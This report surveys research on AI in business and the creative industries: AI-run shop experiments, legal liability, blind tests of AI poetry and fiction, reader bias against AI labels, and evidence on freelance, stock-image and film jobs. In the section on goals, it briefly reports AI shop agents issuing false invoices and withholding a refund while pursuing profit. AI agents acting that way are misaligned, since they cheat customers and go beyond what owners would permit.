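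None of these studies shows that a company earned more by following an AI's strategy. Reviewers rated AI's research ideas lower once people had tried them, and the same could happen with business plans. Companies could test whether AI's strategies earn more by letting AI choose the strategy in randomly selected branches and managers choose it in the others.

### Whether the goals must come from people

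In the trials, a person told every agent to make money. In one sense, this supports the common argument that direction cannot be automated because an AI has to get its goals from someone. But that instruction takes one sentence, and most of a manager's work is turning such an aim into smaller goals.

AI already sets many of the smaller goals. Seymour Cash gave Claudius a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, ruled out profit margins below 50 per cent and told it which orders to deal with first. Luna decided what kind of shop would make a profit, then set the opening hours and attendance rules. They often did this badly. Seymour was off by about $64 when it calculated how far it was from its own target. These were failures of skill, which a better model can fix without a new source of goals.

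The ultimate aim is harder to hand over, partly because owners rarely state it in full. "Make a profit" usually means making a profit without cheating customers, breaking the law or ruining the owner's reputation. The false invoices and the unpaid refund followed the instruction as worded, but almost certainly weren't what a real owner would want. Andon Labs later put some of these unstated conditions into writing, as rules on refunds and sales messages.

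Nobody can list every condition in advance, so an owner may have to revise the aim as new situations arise. Suppose a family bakery could raise its profits by a fifth if it switched to frozen dough. The owner may never have considered how much she cares about baking. An AI that knew her well might predict whether she would want the switch, and ask only when it was unsure. She would then make fewer decisions, but the bakery would still be run as she wished.

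The need for humans to choose the aims therefore protects owners much better than it protects managers. If one person owns ten shops, each with its own manager, AI could take over the work of all ten managers while the owner still chooses the aim. Petersson expects something like this in large companies. He told Fortune's conference that senior executives would remain but a future chief operating officer might not have many colleagues.

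### Who is legally responsible

Companies have a legal reason to keep people, whether or not people make better decisions than an AI. An AI can't own a shop, sign a lease or pay damages. Stan explains that Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works in Luna's shop and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. If Claudius had gone ahead with the onion contract, the authorities would have pursued a company or a person.

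Courts have been unreceptive to businesses that blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An owner whose AI fixes prices with a competitor could face much more serious consequences.

Some laws directly require human involvement. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, which would normally include firing a barista in Stockholm. Such rules can preserve a role for people even where AI makes better decisions.

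Rules that require human directors don't guarantee that those directors do much. A director could approve whatever the AI recommends, and she would still be liable if it went wrong. Liability gives her a reason to check the decisions that could ruin her, such as contracts and dismissals, and to leave minor ones, such as the price of root beer, to the AI. Insurance would weaken that reason, unless the insurer insisted on the checks. Legislators could also change the rules, perhaps by letting a company run without human directors if it sets aside enough money to pay for the harm it causes.

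## Stories, poems and pictures judged blind

Only readers can judge whether a poem works, and their opinion depends partly on who they believe wrote it. Researchers therefore ask people to judge creative work blind, without knowing whether a person or an AI made it.

A blind test can show that people like work produced by AI. Readers might, for example, prefer an AI's sonnet to one by Shakespeare when they don't know which is which. That preference doesn't show that AI will start a style that others follow, or that audiences will accept work without a human author.

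### ChatGPT against famous poets

For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Porter and Machery collected 50 poems by ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems "in the style of" each poet and kept the first five for each, rather than choosing the best. Then 1,634 people each read ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, and guessed whether a person or AI had written each one. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

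In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT's poems scored about a point higher for overall quality. Of the 14 qualities rated, including rhythm and beauty, originality was the only one on which they had no clear lead.

The judges were ordinary readers, and about 90 per cent of those in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. Porter and Machery think these readers liked the AI's poems because they were simple and direct, and took their enjoyment as a sign that a person had written them. Davis (2024) judges the poems much more harshly in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Both views could be right, since someone who seldom reads poetry may well prefer a banal poem that rhymes to a difficult one by T. S. Eliot.

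Research on pictures has found similar results. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) summarises studies in which people had trouble telling AI art from human art and tended to prefer the AI art when neither was labelled.

### Trained writers against AI

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) set a harder test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. Three AI models wrote passages from the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI. The writers never judged their own passages.

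In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often judges chose the AI's passage. The figures for fine-tuned AI are the study's estimates, and the others are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Judges and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
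| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29 per cent | 74 per cent |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57 per cent | 70 per cent |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51 per cent | 80 per cent |

General readers thought the AI wrote better even before fine-tuning. Trained writers clearly disagreed before fine-tuning but agreed after it. Fine-tuning seems to have helped partly by removing clichés and other features typical of AI writing. A leading AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the original AI passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

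In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the judges' written explanations of their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences served the whole. The writers also agreed with one another much more. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.41 for writing quality in the first round, and the general readers scored 0.08. As a group, the general readers leaned slightly towards AI, but their individual judgements agreed little more than they would have by chance.

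People had made many of the creative decisions before the AI started writing. Five doctoral students in English literature helped to choose the authors and develop the prompts, which described each author's style and the events of the passage. Those events came from a passage the real author had already written, so the AI didn't have to invent the scene. But each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so nobody chose the best of several drafts.

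The trained writers had disadvantages too. They had to imitate another author, which most of them don't want to do for a living, and they worked from 20 samples while the fine-tuned model had learned from all of that author's books. Passages of 450 words also don't test whether a writer can sustain a plot. The experiment, which used models that are now old, is strong evidence that AI can write good prose to a detailed brief.

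More recent tests used complete stories. For *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. They rated the AI's stories more highly. They could not reliably tell whether a person or AI had written the story they read, and Holloway, in *News Summary*, reports that readers who considered themselves experts on literature did no better. Self-described experts on AI did beat chance. With only three stories of each kind, though, the ratings depend heavily on which stories the researchers used, and three different stories by people might have been rated above the AI's.

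More than 86,000 readers compared passages in a New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, and 54 per cent preferred those written by AI. The readers chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but the result is close to the 57 per cent in the table.

### Choosing which poem to print

Writers throw away much of what they write, and an editor who picks one poem from a pile makes a creative judgement. If a person picks the AI's best work for a blind test, the results therefore partly reflect that person's judgement.

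Porter and Machery describe two earlier studies in which human involvement changed the result. Köbis and Mossink found that readers could tell AI poems from human ones when the AI poems were chosen at random, but not when a person had selected the best. Hitsuwari and colleagues found that readers rated AI haiku about as highly as human haiku when nobody intervened, and more highly when a person contributed without writing the poems from scratch.

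The value of selection depends on the selector's taste and on how much the drafts vary. The best of ten drafts, like the best of ten training runs, will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Nobody picks perfectly, so the expected gain is:

gain ≈ *r* × 1.5 × *σ*

*r* is the correlation between the editor's scores and the readers', and *σ* is the standard deviation of the drafts' quality. An editor with a correlation of 0.6 gains 0.9 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.3 gains half as much. If the drafts are all about equally good, even an editor whose scores match the readers' perfectly gains almost nothing.

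AI can also do the selecting, but it has not always done it well. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges scored AI-written poems in the style of China's Tang dynasty, and two professional scholars scored 150 of them. The AI judges rated three models about equally, but the scholars rated one of them, Qwen, far above the others. On theme and language, the AI's scores correlated with the scholars' at only about 0.3. For Qwen's poems, the scores did not correlate significantly on any quality. Two scholars are a small panel, and better models may judge better, but the AI judge on the freelance projects failed in a similar way.

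A person can do much more than select from a model's output. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a seven-month workshop in which expert feedback shaped a language model into a poet, without retraining. Afterwards, 50 humanities students and graduates each read three of its poems and three by well-known poets. They labelled 54 per cent of the human poems and 52 per cent of the AI's as human, so they did about as well as guessing. A commercial publisher then published a collection with the model credited as the author.

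The workshop's experts did roughly what an art director does for an illustrator, but spent much longer on it than most art directors could. The blind test compared the finished poems with those of established poets, so it doesn't show how much the experts added. To measure that, readers would also have to judge poems the same model wrote before the workshop.

### Better stories that are more alike

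AI can also supply the idea for a story that a person then writes. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people who were not professional writers to each write an eight-sentence story. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. A separate group of 600 ordinary readers then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

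| Compared with writers who had no AI | Up to one idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as readers rated it | +5.4 per cent | +8.1 per cent |
| Usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) | +3.7 per cent | +9.0 per cent |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The last row comes from a computer's comparison of the stories' meaning, on a scale of 0 to 100. The increases are less than a point, but they amount to 9 to 11 per cent of the range for stories in the group without AI, which was only about eight points. Writers who could ask for AI ideas also stayed closer to what GPT-4 proposed.

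Each reader rated only six stories, so readers could find each story more novel even though the stories as a group had grown more alike. A story about a teenager who finds a door to another world might seem fresh the first time and tiresome by the fortieth. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which every writer gains by using AI but the public ends up with a narrower range of stories.

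The gains went mostly to the people who did worst on a word test of creativity. With up to five ideas, their stories were about as good as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing. AI may therefore have narrowed the range of quality as well as the range of ideas. That matters to anyone who wants only the best story. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that AI raises the average from 6 to 7 but cuts the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.5:

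| | Typical story | Expected best of 10 | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| With AI | 7 | 7.8 | 8.3 |

A company that needs one decent story for its newsletter should use AI, but a magazine that prints one submission in 100 would do better if its contributors didn't use it. An editor also contributes less when the submissions are so similar, because the choice among them matters less.

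The problem persists in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had written on Reddit from the same kind of prompts. Although any one AI story might resemble a person's, the AI stories were more like one another than the human ones were, and those by the most advanced models converged on a generic plot.

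The obvious remedies have done little. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried telling the models what to avoid and raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random, but neither made a meaningful difference. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that particular briefs and prompts could make single ideas more novel, but that all the models' ideas still fell within the same limited range. Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites evidence that separately trained models give similar answers, and that stories with quite different wording can have largely the same plot.

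*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) attributes much of the sameness to the final stages of training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of. If most people mildly like one kind of ending, a model that always writes it will score well. The paper's remedy is to train the model further on creative writing, then reward it for variety across a group of stories, including their genre, style, tone and names. This addresses the cause more directly than a better prompt would. But a model could learn to vary the genre and names while keeping the same plot, so researchers would have to check that plots vary too.

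Fine-tuning models on individual authors is another way to get variety. Thirty models, each trained on a different novelist, should write in thirty different styles, but those styles would all come from people.

### Starting a style that others follow

Most of the blind tests called for imitation or for one good piece, so they provide little evidence of whether AI can take an art form in a new direction. A convincing passage in Atwood's style, for example, shows only that an AI can imitate an established writer.

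One indirect measure is how much of a book's wording already appears in other books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a detector to look for AI text in 14,419 mostly self-published Amazon novels. They then measured how much of each bestseller was made up of phrases of five or more words that already appeared in a few other books but not in a huge sample of the web.

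| Group of 200 books | Share of text made up of rare borrowed phrases |
|---|---|
| Bestsellers with more than a quarter AI text | 41.6 per cent |
| Self-published bestsellers with no detected AI text | 37.2 per cent |
| Winners and nominees of major literary prizes | 19.1 per cent |

The AI bestsellers that earned more also borrowed more. But the human bestsellers were much closer to the AI ones than to the prize-winners in how much they borrowed. Most commercial novelists don't start new styles either, and their readers don't seem to mind. So even if AI never originates anything, it can compete with most working writers. The measure has little to do with plot or form, and a writer could change the direction of the novel while using many familiar phrases.

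*IDEAFix* concludes that models are good at recombining what they have learned but less capable of producing ideas that break with it. To test this properly, researchers could train a model only on paintings from before 1860 and see whether it produced anything like Impressionism. They would have to be careful about how they selected from its pictures. A historian who searched a million of them for one that looked like a Monet would be supplying the direction herself, because she already knows how painting developed after 1860.

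Whether AI can lead an art form depends on whether other artists follow it. To test this, researchers could publish AI works and comparable human works without naming the source, then track whether later artists took up features that had been rare before. This would take years, and researchers would have to separate influence from volume, since people may pick up an AI's habits just because they see them every day. None of the experiments described here has done this, so there is no good evidence yet that AI has led an art form, and the blind tests can't show that it is unable to.

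### When readers know that AI made it

Telling people that a work came from AI usually lowers their opinion of it. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people who believed that AI had written the poems rated them about 0.8 points lower than people who believed a poet had, regardless of who wrote them. Sears and Weisberg found a similar effect with stories. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the largest body of evidence, 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. According to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's summary of this research, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026), people found identical writing less authentic and enjoyable when they thought AI had been involved.

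Some of these effects may have more to do with prestige than with AI. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they were attributed to "a famous 20th-century poet" than to a computer program. Attributing them to an unknown human poet might have had a smaller effect.

The penalty for an AI label doesn't always appear. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.7 with a human label, 4.5 with an AI label and 4.4 with no label. The differences were not statistically significant, but with about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed a moderate penalty.

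Raters also give up nothing when they score a work, and they may not act on their ratings. Abel and Johnson prompted GPT-4 to write a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the same first part, but only half knew that AI had written it, while the rest thought Brown had. The researchers then stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the end.

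They set the price at random after people had made their offers. Anyone who had offered at least that much read the ending and paid the price, not their offer. People therefore did best to offer what the ending was worth to them, since a lower offer could mean missing an ending they wanted and a higher one could mean overpaying.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered only 0.2 cents less on average and were willing to type for practically as long. About 37 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful. Even in that group, the label made no significant difference to offers.

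This is good evidence that a stated preference for human work can disappear when someone wants to know how a story ends. It is weaker evidence about bookshops, where people decide before they start reading, pay more than 50 cents and may like others to see what they have bought. The preference survived in Imas and Mandel's experiment with exclusive goods, perhaps because people care more about who made something they will own or show off than about who wrote a story they will read once.

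None of the novels in the Amazon study disclosed whether it contained AI text, so their sales show what people buy when they aren't told. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles but 12 per cent of early sales, so they sold less well on average. But their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, and one of them took $643,000 from some 80,000 sales. These figures are uncertain because they depend on AI detectors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced, and prose from a model tuned on one author might have passed as human.

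Those buyers did not know they were paying for AI prose, and many presumably imagined a person behind the pen name. The people who used AI may also have come up with the premise, edited the text and chosen what to publish. The sales therefore suggest that AI can help produce work people like, but not whether readers would accept that work without a human author.

Publishers have been less accepting. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues recount that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that other authors have lost deals or had books withdrawn after accusations of using AI. Since readers can hardly tell AI writing from human writing, such accusations could also ruin an author who didn't use AI.

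A retailer could settle much of this by showing an accurate AI label to a random half of its customers before they buy, then following both groups for a year or two. The label might barely reduce sales of the first book but still matter later, if readers are less inclined to look out for the next book by an author who isn't a real person.

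## What has happened to creative workers' jobs and pay

A writer's or illustrator's income depends on whether clients still hire her, whichever story or picture people prefer in a blind test. Researchers first looked for a change in online freelance markets, where clients buy one short project at a time and can switch to AI almost immediately. Employers usually take longer to switch, because an employee does many tasks and AI may do only some of them.

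### Isolating the effect of a new AI tool

Suppose the average writer on a freelance site earns $1,000 a month before an AI writing tool appears and $850 a year later. Over the same year, the average video editor, whose work the tool can't do, goes from $1,000 to $950. If a weak economy cost both of them $50, the tool cost the writer the other $100:

(850 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −100

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It shows cause only if writers' and editors' earnings would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' earnings moved together before the tool arrived. The method also requires that nothing else affects only writers at the same time, such as a cut in companies' marketing budgets, and that the tool doesn't affect editors. If writers who lose work start competing for editing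 jobs, editors earn less too, and the comparison understates writers' losses. If clients use the money they save on writing to buy more video, editors earn more, and the comparison overstates those losses.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, applied this method to about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers who did writing, editing and proofreading got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less, relative to people in less affected occupations. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had appeared earlier that year, and freelancers in design, image editing and art lost 2.1 per cent of their jobs and 5.2 per cent of their earnings.

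Coincidence is less likely because the results were so similar for two tools and two groups of workers. The groups being compared had also followed similar trends beforehand, although the image comparison had only a few months of earlier data. The 2 per cent figure comes from a count of jobs transformed to handle the many months when a freelancer has none, so it isn't a plain percentage. A writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level.

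In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that job posts for easily automated writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* gives the study's figures by field, including falls of 30 per cent for writing and 17 per cent for graphic design and 3D modelling. These falls are much larger than the ones Hui and his co-authors found, but the two studies measured different things. Some posts never lead to a hire, and if freelancers leave the site, those who stay share the remaining work.

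The best evidence on later years comes from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. The study scored each kind of work's exposure by how many of its tasks would take at most half the time with a language model. Contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by about 7 per cent relative to work with no exposure. The gap was 9.6 per cent in the last year of the data, so it was still widening more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

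That is a smaller fall than many translators would probably expect. The true effect could be larger, because the scores cover only language models. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* lists logo design and music production among the categories with a score of zero, although AI now makes logos and songs. If designers and music producers also lost work to AI, the comparison understates the translators' loss. It also leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts. But the effect could also be smaller, because Siddiq and Zhang followed only people who already had work in 2022. A contract that went to a newcomer therefore counts as a loss, even though a person still got it.

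Studies of particular kinds of work are consistent with this. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, reports that freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs.

### Experience has been poor protection

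Hui and colleagues found no sign that clients replaced the cheapest freelancers first and kept the best. Freelancers with higher past earnings, better ratings or more demanding previous jobs did no better than the rest, and may have done worse. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers say more firmly that top freelancers lost the most, but many of the differences in their paper were not statistically significant.

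To study what clients seemed to pay for, Siddiq and Zhang built a model that predicted each freelancer's contracts from her self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate, and measured how much each contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the first three together became 7.8 per cent less important to the prediction after ChatGPT's release, and hourly rate became 1.1 per cent more important. By the last year of the data, these figures were 10.1 and 1.8 per cent. UCLA Anderson Review adds that cheaper freelancers in the most exposed fields were winning 7.9 per cent more contracts by then.

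This is probably because AI helps weaker freelancers most. If a $20-an-hour copywriter with AI writes nearly as well as a $60-an-hour one, fewer clients will pay the difference. However, Siddiq and Zhang can't rule out that the jobs themselves changed. Clients may now be posting simpler jobs that never required an expert. Experience can become more valuable where people work with AI instead of competing with it. Teutloff and colleagues found that in fields such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

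A top-rated copywriter may have earned her ratings by carrying out briefs very well, not by directing the work. These studies suggest that skill in carrying out briefs is losing value. They don't show whether clients would pay more for someone who could tell them what the brief should have been.

### When a picture site let AI in

Stock-image sites sell ready-made pictures to businesses and journalists. One of the largest began accepting AI images in December 2022, provided that sellers labelled them. It banned AI images from some parts of the market, mainly because of legal concerns about images containing brand names. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used those parts as the comparison group. The site charges the same for every image, so sellers of AI images couldn't win sales by charging less.

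The table gives the newer estimates from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Change after the site admitted AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136 per cent | −15 per cent |
| Active artists | +47 per cent | −29 per cent |
| Sales | +82 per cent | −28 per cent |

For every 100 images the site sold before the change, it sold 182 afterwards, 72 made without AI and 110 with it. Human artists' sales fell by about the same proportion as their number, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. Most of the loss seems to have fallen on those who stopped, although some of them may have switched to making AI images.

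These figures depend on the method and the data. An earlier version of the study put the rise in total sales at 39 per cent, less than half the newer estimate. If artists moved from the open parts of the market to the closed ones, the comparison would also overstate the damage. Goldberg finds that human artists have responded by moving into niches, but these may not protect them for long. In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam found that production in some niche markets had shifted almost entirely to AI. Human artists fared better in pictures of people, perhaps because the site requires a legal release for anyone's likeness.

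Artists who make pictures for fans have also posted less work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, around the launch of NovelAI's image generator in October 2022. A month later, 22 per cent of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with only 4 per cent of new comics, in which a character must look the same from panel to panel. Illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1 per cent less than if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. Those who linked to commercial sites, for example to sell subscriptions, posted 14.3 per cent less.

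The most productive 1 per cent of illustrators reduced their posting more than the rest, as did those who mainly drew characters from series that had attracted many AI pictures. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, which matters because attention brings artists subscriptions and commissions. Kim and colleagues measured posts and bookmarks but not income. Comic artists may lose their advantage, because it came from a technical weakness of 2022 image generators.

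### Film jobs began falling before AI could make films

Film looks like the clearest case of mass job losses in a creative industry. The table, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), shows employment in US film and video production.

| Month | Jobs | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Highest point |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Before that year's strikes |
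| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | After the strikes |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

By January 2023 the industry had already lost 55,700 jobs, more than half of the total fall. ChatGPT had been out for two months, and no AI could produce usable film footage. Writers and then actors went on strike later that year, and the Bureau attributes part of the downward trend to strikes but doesn't mention AI.

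AI, smaller budgets at streaming companies and filming abroad could all have contributed to the loss of another 47,600 jobs between February 2024 and February 2026, when AI video improved rapidly. The timing is some evidence against AI as the main cause, because the decline should then have sped up as the tools improved, unless studios were slow to adopt them. Instead, hours worked in film and video fell by 15.8 per cent in 2023, 10.7 per cent in 2024 and 4.1 per cent in 2025, according to FRED's *Hours Worked for Information*, a government data series that includes the self-employed. In California, FRED's *All Employees* shows a loss of about 40,000 film jobs in 2023 and almost no change in 2024.

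Other creative industries have shrunk too. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counts more than 200,000 creative jobs lost in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Losses on this scale previously came only with recessions, which makes AI a plausible cause. But Politano says AI's share of the losses is extremely hard to prove, partly because media companies say little about how much they use it.

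Figures by occupation look much better than figures by industry, though they are older. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, compared artistic occupations in the United States up to 2024. Earnings in the occupations more exposed to AI kept pace with the others, and artists in them worked longer hours. Employment grew more slowly in some exposed occupations in 2023, but the differences were modest. Averages like these can miss people who gave up working as artists, because they are no longer counted in those occupations.

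Music shows how much a study's findings can depend on its measure of exposure to AI. Music directors and composers score about 0.70 in the index that Makridis uses, the highest of the artistic occupations he mentions. Siddiq and Zhang's index gives audio and music production a score of zero. A fall in musicians' work would therefore count as evidence of harm from AI in Makridis's study but make such harm harder to detect in Siddiq and Zhang's.

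In advertising, mergers make it harder to tell how many job cuts are due to AI. Omnicom announced about 4,000 job cuts in December 2025 after buying its rival Interpublic, and merged agencies need fewer staff with or without AI.

In the survey reported in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 80 per cent of artists believed they were competing with AI and 90 per cent thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn, while 54 per cent said it had reduced their income. Artists who feel strongly about AI may have been more likely to respond, and those who lose a client can't always tell whether AI was the reason.

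### Does AI take the routine jobs and spare the creative ones?

The urbanist Richard Florida, who popularised the term "creative class" in 2002, doesn't expect AI to eliminate that class. In an interview in October 2026, he said AI would make "certain kinds of creative work more valuable". The page title of the Fortune article, Gioino's *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (2026), summarises his view as AI coming for the "grind-out jobs". Florida himself divides work into manual, cognitive and social. He thinks AI is automating the first two and making social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable.

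Gioino gives some figures that fit his view. Film and sound recording lost about 120,000 jobs between August 2022 and August 2026, while performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000. But theatres and stadiums were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so they might have hired more people anyway.

The evidence from freelancers and illustrators fits less well with the simpler version of the claim, that routine jobs disappear and creative ones remain. Drawing a new picture of a Pokémon is creative work, and the artists who drew the most of these pictures cut back the most. Writers and designers with the best records lost work along with everyone else.

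Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, tested the related idea that AI takes the tasks people dislike. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on questions such as whether each was creative, left them free to decide how to do it or made them happy. They then had GPT-4o imitate such workers and rate 10,131 tasks from the same government database that lists the art director's duties. They used patents to judge how exposed tasks were to AI, and compared those with high and low exposure.

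The more exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationships. One exposed task was formulating a basic layout, which is when an art director has her ideas. On these results, Florida is right about social skills, but creative tasks are among those most at risk.

The finding about creativity is the weakest. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, six of the seven main differences remained, but the difference in creativity did not, so it may reflect how GPT-4o represents people's jobs. The differences could also be as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and exposure is not evidence that anyone has lost a task.

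Other research also suggests that enjoyable work has become more exposed to automation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares 417 occupations. On estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying, but on the latest estimates that relationship weakens or even reverses.

An art director who gives up sketching layouts might produce more campaigns but enjoy her job less, and pay and employment figures would not show this. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that people make a rough sketch or write down their main ideas before seeing any from AI, and mark the parts they want to do themselves. But employers would have to value this enough to accept slower work. Some artists at large companies told the survey's researchers that managers had pressed them to use AI because it was faster.

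### Directors and the juniors who would replace them

If AI takes over production and leaves direction to people, jobs for creative directors should have held up while jobs for illustrators and animators shrank. The official film figures can't test this because they count directors, animators and everyone else together. Exposure scores don't help much either, because the index Makridis uses predicts nearly the same effect for art directors, producers and directors (scored about 0.50) as for animators (scored 0.54). A proper test would follow job titles within the same agencies and studios, and allow for directors who now do the production work themselves with AI.

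The training problem that Autor and Thompson discuss for software engineers could affect artists too. Petre and Ticona argue that the work AI replaces fastest is the work new artists rely on to improve and pay their bills. Their example is Karla Ortiz, who supported herself early on by colouring comics and making art for video games. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI will replace the "median human" in most fields but not the top performers. Petre and Ticona reply that a median writer in her twenties may become a great one by her forties if she gets enough practice.

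Hiring fewer juniors would take time to reduce the number of new creative directors. If one junior in ten eventually becomes a good creative director, an industry that cuts its intake from 1,000 juniors a year to 300 will later have 30 new directors a year instead of 100. It could make up some of the difference by choosing or training juniors better. In *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*, Foley (2026) reports that the design and advertising organisation D&AD has warned that the industry is already cutting things AI can't replace.

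*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who check AI's work can lose the skills they need to check it well. As their pay falls, they have less time to study, so they rely more on AI and their skills lose further value. This argument is plausible, but the decline in skills has not been measured. Freelancers also use AI to explore new skills, but they hesitate to rely on it as their main teacher because it is inconsistent.

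A junior with AI could also practise directing much earlier. She could compare fifty finished versions of an advertisement in a week, when her predecessors might have worked on one. She would still need someone to tell her which version the client should run and why, or a chance to run one and see how it does. An agency that lets juniors choose real advertisements for small clients might train their judgement better than one that has them resize posters for two years.

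### Copyright and union contracts

US copyright law gives companies a reason to involve people even if AI does the work better, because it protects only work with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in a case about a picture whose only listed author was an AI system, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. A studio that released a film made entirely by AI would therefore have little power to stop others from copying it.

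People can claim copyright in what they add to AI-generated work. In 2023, the US Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. In January 2025, it concluded that someone who only writes prompts doesn't control the result enough to be its author. It has compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. So an art director who only tells AI what to make is doing directional work, but isn't the author of the result under current US rules.

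This gives studios and publishers a reason to have people write, draw or edit, but doesn't require them to employ any particular number. One editor might contribute enough for copyright to protect a whole book's text or arrangement. The rule also matters less for an advertisement that runs for a week than for a film that earns money for decades. Politano thinks companies hide their use of AI partly to protect their copyrights, which may make AI's effect on jobs harder to measure.

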